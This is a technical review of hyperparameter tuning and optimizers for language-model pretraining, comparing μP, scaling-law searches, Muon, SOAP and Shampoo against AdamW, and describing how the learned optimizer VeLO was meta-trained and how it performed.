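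The program mostly tests small models, and most of its trials took less than 2% of the compute of a run at the target size. It can stop once the predicted setting for the large model is certain enough. In tests that included real training runs of Llama-style models with 9.4 million to 600 million parameters, it needed less than a tenth of the compute of grid search. The real runs tuned only the learning rate. A grid confined to the smallest models would also take little compute, but Chen and Ament's team found it inefficient, because a trend measured over a narrow range of sizes gives unreliable predictions for much larger ones.

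Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, studied the related problem of predicting the loss of larger models. Their Bayesian search begins with small runs and gradually allows larger ones. It recovered nearly the same scaling curve as a full grid of runs while using 10 to 100 times less compute. But they replayed existing training records instead of starting new runs, so the savings haven't been confirmed in a live project. With 1% of the grid's compute, the predicted losses for extremely large runs differed from the full-grid predictions by up to about 1.6% on average. That is fairly accurate for loss, but it corresponds to a much larger difference in compute.

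Zhou and colleagues cut the number of runs by training each proxy on about 120 billion tokens and extrapolating its loss curve to 500 billion. This let them estimate the best learning rate for long runs without completing any.

### Formulas against μP at 12 billion parameters

Zhou and colleagues also compared the two approaches directly on two mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. One model had 4 billion parameters in total and the other had 12 billion, of which 1.3 billion were active for each token. The researchers trained each model twice on 500 billion tokens, once with a single learning rate predicted by their formula and once with μTransfer. The models trained with the predicted learning rate did clearly better on English and Chinese knowledge tests throughout training.

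This is rare evidence from runs of a realistic length, but it does not isolate the effect of μP. The μTransfer version adjusted for the longer run using Apple's token rule, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues had tested only with a cosine schedule. Zhou and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant after warmup, so a poor adjustment for training length could have caused some of the difference.

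Zhou and colleagues also found no significant gain from separate learning rates for the embeddings, the output layer, the hidden layers and the router (the part that assigns tokens to experts). Apple did find a gain from separate settings, but the two results could both be correct because the experiments differed. Zhou and colleagues put all the hidden weights in one group, while most of Apple's gain came from differences among the weight matrices inside each layer. Their proxies were also 11 to 60 times larger than Apple's, and the advantage of separate settings appears to shrink with size.

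### What developers disclose

The most detailed recent account of tuning a large model comes from the South Korean company Kakao. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, describe a mixture-of-experts model with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, trained on 10 trillion tokens with the Muon optimizer. They combined μP with a fitted formula:

1. They checked that μP kept the best learning rate constant as they widened a small model eightfold, from 0.6 billion to 30.7 billion parameters. The number of experts grew along with the width, while the number of layers stayed the same.
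2. They trained five small proxies with different learning rates and compared their losses after various numbers of tokens. At each point, they fitted a curve to find the best rate.
3. They fitted a power law to those best rates and extended it to 10 trillion tokens.

This approach saved compute because μP had removed model size from the search. Testing two more widths would have added nearly four times the compute of the five proxy runs. According to Kim and colleagues, the final run used about 98 times as much compute as those five runs combined, so tuning used about 1% as much as the final run. The usual estimate, with 17 billion active parameters, gives a smaller final run and raises that figure to about 6%. Both percentages are well below the 23% limit for a speedup of 1.3.

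Kakao's engineers set the batch size at 32 million tokens to make the best use of their GPUs, rather than tuning it. Ajroldi and colleagues describe this as common practice, because the batch size that gives the lowest loss is often too small to use modern chips fully. The best learning rate found for a large run is therefore often the best only for a batch size chosen to suit the hardware.

Kakao's engineers also stopped training the proxy models before the final phase, when the learning rate falls, and averaged each model's weights over recent steps to imitate that phase's effect. This let them take many measurements from each run. But Ajroldi and colleagues found that the final phase usually lowers the loss more for models trained at high learning rates, so choosing a rate before that phase could favor one that is too low unless the averaging corrects for the difference.

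Several other developers have published the formulas they use to choose settings. DeepSeek's formula, as listed by Li and colleagues, depends only on total compute. For every tenfold increase in compute, it lowers the learning rate by 25% and roughly doubles the batch size. MiniCPM and Meituan instead base the batch size on the loss they expect the model to reach.

Published formulas show how a developer chose its settings, but not how close those settings were to the best ones. Kakao's model trained stably and did well in evaluations, which rules out a badly wrong learning rate. To measure a smaller error, the company would have needed to train the 155-billion-parameter model again at a different learning rate.

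## How much faster than well-tuned AdamW are the best hand-designed optimizers?

The tuning methods above mostly keep AdamW's formula and look for better settings. Researchers have also designed new formulas by hand, and a learned optimizer has to beat both AdamW and the best of these. The strongest are matrix-preconditioned optimizers, which transform each layer's gradient as a whole matrix instead of entry by entry. In the most careful tests on language models of about a billion parameters, they speed up training by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4 over AdamW. Many papers have claimed a factor of 2 or more, often because they tuned their AdamW baseline poorly.

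### How Muon changes the update

A layer's weights form a matrix, and so do their gradients. Any such matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each linking one combination of the layer's inputs to one combination of its outputs. A pattern's strength is called its singular value. In the running average of the gradients (the momentum), a few patterns are usually much stronger than the rest. AdamW rescales each matrix entry separately, not each pattern, so the strong patterns can dominate the update.

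Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives all the patterns about the same strength. If the momentum matrix is M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, Muon updates the weights with UVᵀ. This operation is called orthogonalization. Computing it exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it by Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications:

1. Divide M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value is above 1. Call the result X.
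2. Replace X with aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, where a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.
3. Repeat step 2 until it has run five times.

Each pass leaves the patterns alone and changes every singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. Here is what happens to a strong, a weak and a very weak pattern:

| Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 |
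| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |

The strongest pattern starts out 90 times as strong as the weakest, and after five passes they are about equal. Their strengths keep moving between roughly 0.7 and 1.1 instead of settling at 1, but this seems to matter little. When NVIDIA researchers replaced the iteration with an exact calculation, the loss fell only slightly.

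Muon updates only the matrices in the hidden layers. AdamW still updates the embeddings, the output layer and small parameters such as biases. Muon saves memory by storing one running average for each weight it updates, instead of AdamW's two.

### Shampoo and SOAP

Shampoo, from 2018, is an older method with the same aim. For each gradient matrix G, it keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, called L and R, which record how the rows and the columns of the gradient vary together. The original version updates the weights with

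L^(−1/4) · G · R^(−1/4)

If L and R are computed from only the current gradient, this expression equals UVᵀ, so Muon is close to a version of Shampoo that doesn't accumulate past correlations.

SOAP uses L and R to rotate the gradient into coordinates in which its rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated. It then runs Adam in those coordinates and rotates the result back. Both methods need considerably more memory than AdamW, and the time for their matrix calculations grows with the cube of the layer's width. Software therefore often splits large matrices into blocks, and the standard version of SOAP recalculates the rotation only about every ten steps.

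### Speedups over a weak baseline

Wen and colleagues showed that a poorly tuned baseline can make a new optimizer look much faster than it is. Several papers had compared new optimizers with AdamW run at settings from GPT-3, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. On a 100-million-parameter model, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast as it was with those settings, which is as large a speedup as many of those papers claimed.

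Tuning the baseline's learning rate does not always make a comparison fair. The developers of the Sophia optimizer tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text. AdamW's best learning rate was much lower with that software than with properly shuffled text. Wen and colleagues shuffled the text and found no significant speedup from Sophia on models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

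Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar problem with SOAP. The original SOAP tests used settings from popular training software. Those settings lowered the learning rate only to 10% of its peak, applied very little weight decay and added an extra term to the loss. When Semenov and colleagues instead lowered the learning rate to 1% of its peak, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and dropped the extra term, AdamW did better than SOAP on a 583-million-parameter model.

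Comparing two optimizers partway through a run may also give the wrong winner. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves can cross several times while the learning rate falls. Early results tend to exaggerate the differences as well.

### Does the speedup shrink as models grow?

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. They tuned each optimizer separately by changing one hyperparameter at a time, keeping a change only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. This tuning took too much compute for the largest model, so they extrapolated its settings from the smaller ones.

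No optimizer had a speedup above 1.4, measured in tokens. Optimizers that adjust each weight separately averaged less than 1.2, while the matrix-preconditioned ones reached about 1.3 on models of up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup of Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1, no better than that of NAdamW, a small variation on AdamW that gives more weight to the latest gradient. On ten benchmarks, the largest model averaged 67.2% with AdamW and 67.0% with Muon. A formula fitted to the losses predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and a Chinchilla ratio of 1.

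Qiu and colleagues used models with the same widths and depths but found that the speedup stayed at about 1.4. The table compares the two studies:

| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 190 million to 1.4 billion |
| Chinchilla ratio | 1 to 8 | 1 |
| Batch size | at least 0.4 million tokens | 0.13 million tokens |
| Settings for the largest model | extrapolated from tuned smaller models | scaled by rule from the smallest model |
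| Speedup counted in | tokens | compute, without the optimizer's own work |
| Muon's speedup on the largest model | about 1.1 | about 1.4 |

Batch size and training length probably don't explain the difference. Wen and colleagues used larger batches, which tend to help matrix-preconditioned optimizers more. Their longer runs should also have favored Muon, because they found that the speedup grew with the amount of data.

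Qiu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how settings change with model size. They scaled the learning rate with μP and reduced weight decay in wider models. When they kept both constant, the speedup quickly disappeared as the models grew. When they scaled Muon's settings the way that suits AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1, close to Wen and colleagues' result.

Weight decay is the most likely cause. Its effect at each step depends on ηλ, the learning rate times the decay strength, and Qiu and colleagues found that the best value of this product is inversely proportional to width. With AdamW, η has to fall as width grows, so the product falls even if λ stays at 0.1. With Muon, the best η for the hidden layers hardly changes with width, because orthogonalization already controls the size of the update. λ therefore has to be lowered instead, to about a third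 of its value if the model is three times as wide.

Wen and colleagues adjusted only Muon's learning rate for model size and kept its weight decay fixed. They treated a hyperparameter as independent of size if one value gave a loss within 0.0064 of the best in every setting they had tuned. The disputed speedups also correspond to small differences in loss. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, for a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 193 billion tokens, a speedup of 1.1 corresponds to a loss only about 0.008 lower, and a speedup of 1.4 to one about 0.026 lower. An error in Muon's settings that raised its loss by 0.0064 could therefore hide a good part of its advantage.

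Later work by some of the same researchers supports this explanation. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) link the shrinking speedup to constant weight decay. Their method, Hyperball, drops weight decay and holds the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update constant. Every step then turns the weights by an angle that depends only on the learning rate. They report that Hyperball is 20–30% faster than using weight decay, and that the same settings work across model widths and depths. The largest model had only 1.2 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the gain persists in much larger models.

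According to *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a better optimizer might lower the compute needed for a given loss by a constant factor, saving the same share at every model size. Or it might change the exponent that relates loss to model size, and then its advantage would grow or shrink as models get larger. The paper also cites a much larger estimate, made in 2025 by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, that Muon needs only 52% of AdamW's compute, a 1.9x speedup. Wen and colleagues object that Moonshot gave both optimizers the same values for shared settings, which may have suited Muon better.

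A test at 7 billion parameters could settle much of the dispute, because a steady speedup of 1.4 is easy to distinguish from no speedup. The experimenters would need to tune both the learning rate and the weight decay at full size. Trying three values of each, for example, would take nine runs per optimizer, or 18 for two optimizers. At a Chinchilla ratio of 1, each run would take about four times as much compute as the longest 1.2-billion-parameter run by Wen and colleagues. All 18 would take about 10²³ operations, roughly as much as two of the NVIDIA runs described below. A few of the runs should also use a much higher Chinchilla ratio, since commercial developers train for longer.

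### Small batches and long runs

Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimizers differently. They trained 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 GPU-hours. At the largest size, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS, neither of which is matrix-preconditioned. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower running average of the gradient to AdamW, and MARS reduces random noise in the gradient.

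Batch size probably explains much of this. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning on small models, with batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens. Small batches give noisier gradients, so averaging and noise correction help more. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, where there is less noise to remove.

But the 720-million-parameter models used batches of a million tokens, and tuning probably explains the difference there. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues generally found that rates between 0.004 and 0.008 worked best for a 520-million-parameter model. Wen and colleagues also tuned a separate learning rate for the embeddings when using Muon, which improved its results. Semenov and colleagues did find that Muon improved greatly once they applied weight decay to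 all its matrices, which the original version did not do.

The studies also disagree about long runs. Semenov and colleagues found that SOAP beat AdamW up to the compute-optimal amount of data but fell behind in longer runs, where they mostly reused settings tuned near the compute-optimal length. Wen and colleagues retuned the most important settings for each length, and SOAP's advantage grew. It overtook Muon at a Chinchilla ratio of about 8 and kept its lead at 16. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) also found an advantage for SOAP in long runs. At most training lengths, token speedups were 1.4 to 1.7 for Muon and 1.3 to 1.7 for SOAP, but SOAP reached about 1.9 in the longest runs of a 51-million-parameter model.

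### Fewer steps can take more time

Counting tokens leaves out the time that the optimizer itself takes. For a square matrix of width n, each pass of Newton–Schulz iteration needs three matrix multiplications of about 2n³ operations each, so five passes take 30n³. Processing a batch of B tokens takes about 6n²B operations for the same matrix. Muon therefore adds a share of roughly

30n³ / 6n²B = 5n/B

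For Llama 3 405B, with a width of 16,384 and batches of 16 million tokens, this is 0.5%. For a small model with a width of 384 and batches of 4,096 tokens, it is 47%.

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a single GPU with two similarly small language models, of 18 and 34 million parameters. After the same amount of text, Muon had the lower loss in every pair of runs. But its update took 56–63% of the training time, compared with about 9% for AdamW. Over equal training time, AdamW's average loss was 7.0% better on the smaller model and 3.4% better on the larger one. The slowdown was greater than the operation count predicts, probably because GPUs process small matrices inefficiently. Reducing the five passes to three saved 22% of the time on the larger model and made the average loss only 0.7% worse.

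Very large models pose a different problem, because developers split each weight matrix across many GPUs. With AdamW, each GPU can update its own piece, because the update of one weight does not depend on the others. Muon needs the whole matrix, so the GPUs must either exchange their pieces or repeat the same calculation. *Dion* (2025) points out that the 0.5% estimate for Llama 3 405B assumes no repeated work, but the distributed version of Muon at the time could not avoid repeating work.

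Better software can remove most of this extra time. NVIDIA's version assigns whole matrices to different GPUs and overlaps the communication with other work. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that kept the extra time per step below 10%. Even 10% more time per step would cancel a 1.1x speedup in tokens.

### AlgoPerf measures time to a target

AlgoPerf is a public benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group, that compares training methods by elapsed time. Each entry trains a set of models for tasks such as image classification, speech recognition and translation. Each task has a target result and a time limit, and every entry runs on the same hardware. Entrants can change the optimizer, its schedule, the batch size and the order of the data, but not the model.

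There are two sets of rules:

- **External tuning.** Entrants supply one range of hyperparameters for all tasks. The organizers run five trials with settings from that range and count the time of the fastest one that reaches the target. They repeat this five times and take the median.
- **Self-tuning.** The entry gets no separate trials. It must either use the same settings for every task or adjust them during the run, and any time spent on adjustment counts.

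The score rewards entries that do well on many tasks. For each factor τ, the organizers calculate the share of tasks that an entry finishes within τ times the fastest entry's time. The score is the average of that share over a range of τ. If the fastest entry takes 10 hours on a task, one that takes 15 hours gets credit for that task only when τ is at least 1.5. An entry that misses the target gets no credit for that task.

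*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first competition, which had eight main tasks and 18 entries. A version of Shampoo for multiple GPUs won under external tuning. According to the published running times, it took about 28% less time on average than a tuned NAdamW baseline, a speedup of about 1.4 times. Shampoo won because it did fairly well on almost every task, but it was the fastest entry on only two of the eight, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest. The average also treats an entry that missed a target as if it had finished at the time limit, which makes failures look better than they were. Both Shampoo and the baseline missed the target on one of the image tasks.

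Schedule-Free AdamW won under self-tuning and was the only entry to beat the baseline there, with about 8% less time. The method replaces the final decay of the learning rate with averaging, and keeps three versions of the weights:

- z, which takes the ordinary optimizer steps;
- x, a running average of z, which is the model that people would use;
- y = (1 − β)x + βz, a mixture at which the software computes the gradient.

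Averaging smooths out the noise that a falling learning rate would otherwise remove, so the run can stop at any time.

### The 2026 self-tuning results

In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ran 13 self-tuning entries on newer GPUs and added a language model task, which brought the total to nine. An updated version of Schedule-Free AdamW came first, although it reached the target on only six of the nine.

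The second-place entry was nominally AdEMAMix but in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Its slow running average was set to take full effect over 500,000 steps, but the tasks have planned lengths of only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the extra average did almost nothing. A version that did use the slow average came twelfth. It did very well on the language model, but its settings did not suit the other tasks.

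The better of two Muon entries came sixth, with a score of 0.42. It divided the orthogonalization among the GPUs, while the other repeated the whole calculation on each one. Its score would have been 0.38 without dividing the work and 0.31 without its better hyperparameters. Muon also narrowly missed several targets, and would have come first if the organizers had made all the targets 12% easier.

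A separate test explains why Muon does less well under these rules. The organizers tried 100 random configurations of each of four optimizers on every task. They divided the time limit by the time to the target, estimating that time for runs that did not get there, and averaged the result over the nine tasks:

| Optimizer | Best settings for each task | One setting for all tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
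| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47% |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 66% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 42% |

Muon was clearly the fastest of the three when each optimizer was tuned separately for each task, but it was slightly slower than NAdamW when each used one setting for all tasks. A learned optimizer that adapts to new tasks without tuning could therefore be useful even if it is slower than a carefully tuned Muon. The natural baseline for such an optimizer is Schedule-Free AdamW.

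### Muon at a trillion parameters

Some of the largest developers have already replaced AdamW with Muon for most of the model. Moonshot AI used a Muon variant called MuonClip to train Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports using Muon for most of the model because it learned faster and more stably, while keeping AdamW for the embeddings and the output layer. DeepSeek rescaled Muon's updates to reuse its AdamW hyperparameters.

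These runs show that Muon works at very large scale, but they don't measure a speedup because they have no matching AdamW runs. Kimi K2 was also an unusually good fit for Muon. *Dion3* (2026) explains that Kimi K2's many small experts kept most matrices small, and that the way Moonshot divided the model among GPUs also spread out Muon's calculations with little extra communication. Muon could add more overhead per step in a model with larger matrices.

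NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion trained on 1 trillion. The models used 3 billion and 8 billion parameters per token, so each run took about 5 × 10²² operations. Muon reached a lower loss on both models, and on the larger one it did so with batches of 50 million tokens, twice the size of AdamW's. Its average coding score was 63.5%, compared with 59.0% for AdamW, but its average math score was 80.8%, compared with 84.0%.

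The comparison could overstate or understate Muon's lead. The Muon run on the larger model gradually increased its batch size, while the AdamW baseline apparently did not, so some of the gain may come from the batch schedule. But Khona and colleagues took Muon's learning rate from AdamW's by matching the size of their updates, instead of tuning it. Qiu and colleagues argue that this rule is wrong for Muon as models get wider, so better settings might have increased its lead.

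SOAP was harder to scale up. With large batches, the standard version diverged on an 8-billion-parameter model because it used outdated rotations. Recalculating the rotation at every step, with the current gradient included, fixed this. An improved version had a slightly lower loss than Muon for most of a run on a 30-billion-parameter model, but it needs more memory.

The clearest advantage of Muon and SOAP at this scale may be that they still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. With enough chips, a developer could double the batch size and finish in about half the time, though with the same compute.

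## How does a learned optimizer work, and what did VeLO achieve?

Unlike AdamW, Shampoo or Muon, a learned optimizer must itself be trained before use. This process, called meta-training, adjusts the weights of the optimizer's small neural network over many model-training tasks. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes the most ambitious attempt, a general-purpose optimizer that Google meta-trained for about a month on up to 4,000 chips. On small models, VeLO typically needed less than half as many steps as Adam with a tuned learning rate. It did poorly on large language models, where a faster optimizer would save the most.

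### Two nested loops

Plain gradient descent changes each weight by w ← w − ηg, where g is the gradient. The learning rate η is the only adjustable number. A learned optimizer uses a more flexible rule:

w ← w − U(g; θ)

U is a small neural network with weights θ, which may number a thousand or many more. Besides the gradient, its inputs can include running averages of past gradients, the current value of w, the loss, and the fraction of the training run remaining.

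Meta-training finds a good θ with two loops:

1. The inner loop trains a model from random starting weights for a set number of steps, using U with θ held fixed. The outcome is the meta-loss L(θ), usually the model's average or final training loss.
2. The outer loop estimates how L(θ) would change with θ, adjusts θ to lower it, and starts the inner loop again, often on a different task.

The outer loop therefore uses a whole training run the way ordinary training uses a batch of text. After meta-training ends, θ stays fixed and users run only the inner loop.

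The idea of learning an update rule goes back to the 1990s. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues revived it for deep learning in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016). They applied the same small network to each parameter separately, as AdamW does with its formula, because a network that processed all of a model's gradients together would be far too large. Such an optimizer can run on a model of any size, though it may not train every model well.

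Their network was an LSTM with two layers of 20 units, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. They meta-trained it on runs of 100 steps. On random quadratic functions and a tiny network for recognizing handwritten digits, it beat Adam and three other hand-designed optimizers, each with a tuned learning rate. It still beat them when the digit network had 40 hidden units instead of 20, and when the run lasted 200 steps. But the optimizer stopped working when they switched the digit network's activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies) from a sigmoid to the now more common ReLU. A general-purpose optimizer would have to handle far more varied tasks and much longer runs.

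### Why backpropagation fails over long runs

Andrychowicz and colleagues computed the outer gradient by backpropagating through the steps of the inner loop. Over thousands of steps this takes a great deal of memory, because the software has to store the intermediate states. The gradients also tend to explode, as Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues explain in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018).

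Suppose the inner loop is plain gradient descent on a loss with curvature h. If an early change moves a weight by δ, the next gradient changes by hδ, so one step later the difference is (1 − ηh)δ. After T steps it is

(1 − ηh)^T × δ

Where the loss curves downward, h is negative and the factor in brackets is above 1. If the factor is 1.01, the difference grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps and 440-million-fold in 2,000. Real networks have many curvatures that change during training, but the 2018 experiments showed exponential growth in them too.

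The meta-loss can also change almost abruptly. In one example, the inner loop minimizes a curve with two valleys, starting on the slope above the shallower one. With low momentum the weight settles in the first valley, but slightly more momentum carries it into the deeper one. The final loss drops almost instantly at that threshold, so its slope with respect to momentum is enormous there. Small neural networks behave similarly. When the researchers trained one with Adam for only 40 steps, learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 led to very different models.

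The early remedy was truncation, or backpropagating through only a short window of steps at a time. Andrychowicz and colleagues used windows of 20 steps. Short windows keep the gradients small but favor quick gains, the same bias that affects population-based training. Metz and colleagues showed this by meta-learning only Adam's learning rate on runs of 10,000 steps, starting from 0.001, which was close to the best value. With short windows, meta-training lowered the rate and made the results worse, because the combined gradient from the windows tended to point the wrong way. With windows of 1,000 steps or more, meta-training raised the rate and improved the results.

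### Estimating the gradient from complete runs

Evolution strategies avoid backpropagation through the inner loop. The program adds random noise ε to the optimizer's weights, trains one model with θ + ε and another with θ − ε, and compares the two meta-losses. The estimate from one such pair is

gradient ≈ ε × [L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)] / 2σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In an invented case with σ = 0.1, one optimizer weight gets a change of 0.1 in each direction. The run with the higher value ends at a loss of 2.50 and the run with the lower value at 2.54. The estimate is 0.1 × (−0.04)/0.02 = −0.2, so the outer loop raises that weight.

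Since the noise changes all the weights at once, a single pair cannot separate their effects. Averaging over many pairs isolates each weight's effect, because the contributions of the other weights tend to cancel. The average is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a smoothed meta-loss, whose value at each θ is the average of the original meta-loss over nearby values of θ. Smoothing turns cliffs in the meta-loss into slopes that the outer loop can follow.

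Evolution strategies produce noisy estimates and require two training runs for every pair, but they can still be far more precise than backpropagation. In the 2018 experiments, the variance of the backpropagation estimate started about five orders of magnitude below that of evolution strategies and ended about twenty above it. The researchers weighted the two estimates according to their variance to meta-train an optimizer with about 1,000 weights on inner runs of 10,000 steps. It was faster in elapsed time than tuned hand-designed optimizers on the kind of small image network used in its meta-training.

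*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) introduced a way to update θ before a run ends. The method divides each run into short segments and draws new noise for each. It multiplies a segment's loss by the sum of all the noise so far, not just the latest noise, so the estimate includes the delayed effects of earlier changes to θ. With segments of 100 steps in a 10,000-step run, the outer loop can make 100 updates instead of one, without the bias of truncated windows.

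### How VeLO computes an update

VeLO uses two networks because a single network capable enough to handle many tasks would be too slow to run for every parameter. An LSTM with 512 units runs once per training step for each weight tensor (a matrix or other block of weights). It sets the weights of a tiny network that runs once for each parameter. The tiny network has two hidden layers of four units each. In a model with 200 tensors and 100 million parameters, for example, the LSTM runs 200 times per step and the tiny network runs 100 million times.

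The LSTM receives summaries of the tensor's gradients over several time spans, signals of whether the loss is rising or falling, and the share of the planned run that remains. The LSTMs for different tensors also exchange information. Each LSTM outputs a step-size factor and coefficients that combine a bank of learned weight sets into the tiny network for that tensor. VeLO then scales the tiny network's output by the step-size factor and by the overall size of the tensor's weights. This is a little like the separate settings for each module that Apple's researchers searched for, except that VeLO chooses its settings anew at every step.

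VeLO's steps usually grow quickly at first and shrink toward the end, like a warmup followed by decay, although nobody programmed a learning-rate schedule into it. It also takes smaller steps in wider transformers. Step sizes for different tensors in the same model can differ by up to six orders of magnitude, far more than with the hand-designed optimizers it was compared with.

On one type of Google chip, VeLO's update took 46 times as long per parameter as plain gradient descent. VeLO also needs about twice as much memory as Adam. For a very large model, the extra time can still be small, because many chips share the optimizer's work while each processes a lot of text. Metz and colleagues estimate that VeLO's update would take about 0.3 seconds per step for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, where a full step took 17.6 seconds, an overhead of about 2%. In their actual experiments, the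 overhead ranged from almost nothing to twice the time of the training itself, largely because the software often repeated the same update on every chip.

### A month of meta-training

No ready-made collection of training tasks existed, so the researchers wrote a program that generated them at random. It first chose a type of model, such as an image classifier, an autoencoder (which compresses and reconstructs images) or a small language model. It then picked the data set, width, depth and activation function. Some tasks also had artificial complications, such as delayed gradients or low-precision arithmetic. A separate neural network predicted how long each task would take, and the program rejected the slow ones. The most common limit was 20 microseconds per training step, so nearly all the models were tiny.

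VeLO's meta-loss was the training loss at the end of the run. Earlier work had mostly used the average loss over the run, but using the final loss produced better models. Because this meta-loss doesn't reward early progress, the training loss under VeLO may stay flat or even rise before dropping sharply near the end.

Losses on different tasks are not comparable, so the program rescaled each task's gradient estimate to the same length before averaging. It used plain evolution strategies with complete inner training runs. This takes more compute than the segmented method of Vicol and colleagues, but it is simpler, needs less communication between machines and measures the final loss directly.

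The researchers began with short runs of small models and changed the settings as problems appeared:

| Phase | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smallest tasks, runs of 200 to 20,000 steps | Fast early progress |
| 2 | Medium-sized tasks | VeLO was becoming too specialized in the smallest ones |
| 3 | Return to an earlier version, with twice the batch size | Training diverged on some test tasks |
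| 4 | Larger tasks, runs of up to 200,000 steps | Poor results in long runs |

Metz and colleagues estimate that the meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months, where a TPU-month is one chip running for a month. That may be slightly high, because the job used about 4,000 chips at its peak but as few as 1,000 at other times. Many of the chips were designed for running finished models and would otherwise have been idle, and the meta-training used less than 10% of their capacity for matrix multiplication. The researchers could make only one attempt at full scale, and they describe the procedure as ad hoc and hard to repeat.

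### Several times faster on small models

The main test, VeLOdrome, has 83 tasks that each take less than an hour on a single chip. The researchers trained each model for 10,000 steps with VeLO and measured how many steps Adam needed to reach the same loss. Adam used the best of about 15 learning rates for each task, while VeLO ran once with no tuning. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, it also beat NAdamW with the best of 1,000 settings.

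These speedups count steps, and the Adam baseline kept its learning rate constant, while VeLO had in effect learned to lower its own. The paper's appendix gives a fairer comparison, in which the baseline for each task is the best of several optimizers, including two versions of Adam with a falling learning rate. The appendix also widens the test to 109 tasks, some of them unusual. Here are the speedups in steps:

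| Optimizer | Runs per task | Median over constant-rate Adam | Median over the stronger baseline | 5th percentile over the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 1 | 3.25 | 2.18 | 0.02 |
| NAdamW, ten preset settings | 10 | 1.60 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Shampoo, several versions | 90 | 3.01 | 1.61 | 0.58 |
| NAdamW, broad search | 1,000 | 2.70 | 1.75 | 1.07 |

VeLO's median speedup is about a third smaller against the stronger baseline, but 2.18 times is still impressive for a single run. VeLO is also risky, because on the worst 5% of tasks (last column), the baseline needed at most 2% of the steps to match its result. The broad NAdamW search was slightly faster than the baseline even there. VeLO's worst failures were mostly on tasks that involved training other learned optimizers or estimating gradients with evolution strategies.

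VeLO also did well on some models much larger than those in its meta-training. It matched or beat the best of 20 Adam trials on five of six tasks from an early version of the AlgoPerf benchmark, judged by training loss. It clearly failed only on a network that predicts the properties of molecules. When the researchers gave Adam 100 trials in a later test, VeLO fell behind on translation as well. So part of VeLO's advantage came from comparing its single untuned run with a fairly small search for Adam.

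Further meta-training on a particular model can help a team that trains that model repeatedly. Five days of this on 16 chips raised VeLO's speedup over Adam on one small transformer from 3.2x to 4.2x. Some of the gain carried over to a version four times as wide, which trained about 10% faster than with the original VeLO.

### Large models and long runs

VeLO did worse relative to the baselines on models with more than about 500 million parameters. Very few of its meta-training tasks used models even 5% of that size. On vision transformers, which process images much as language models process text, VeLO kept up with a tuned Adam at the smaller sizes but fell behind at 300 million parameters and clearly lost at 650 million. Google's engineers had refined that Adam baseline over more than a year.

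Language models became unstable earlier, at 100 million parameters, where many runs diverged because the model's internal values kept growing. A small amount of weight decay stabilized these runs but gave VeLO a setting to tune. With weight decay, VeLO outperformed Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, on small batches but did worse on very large ones.

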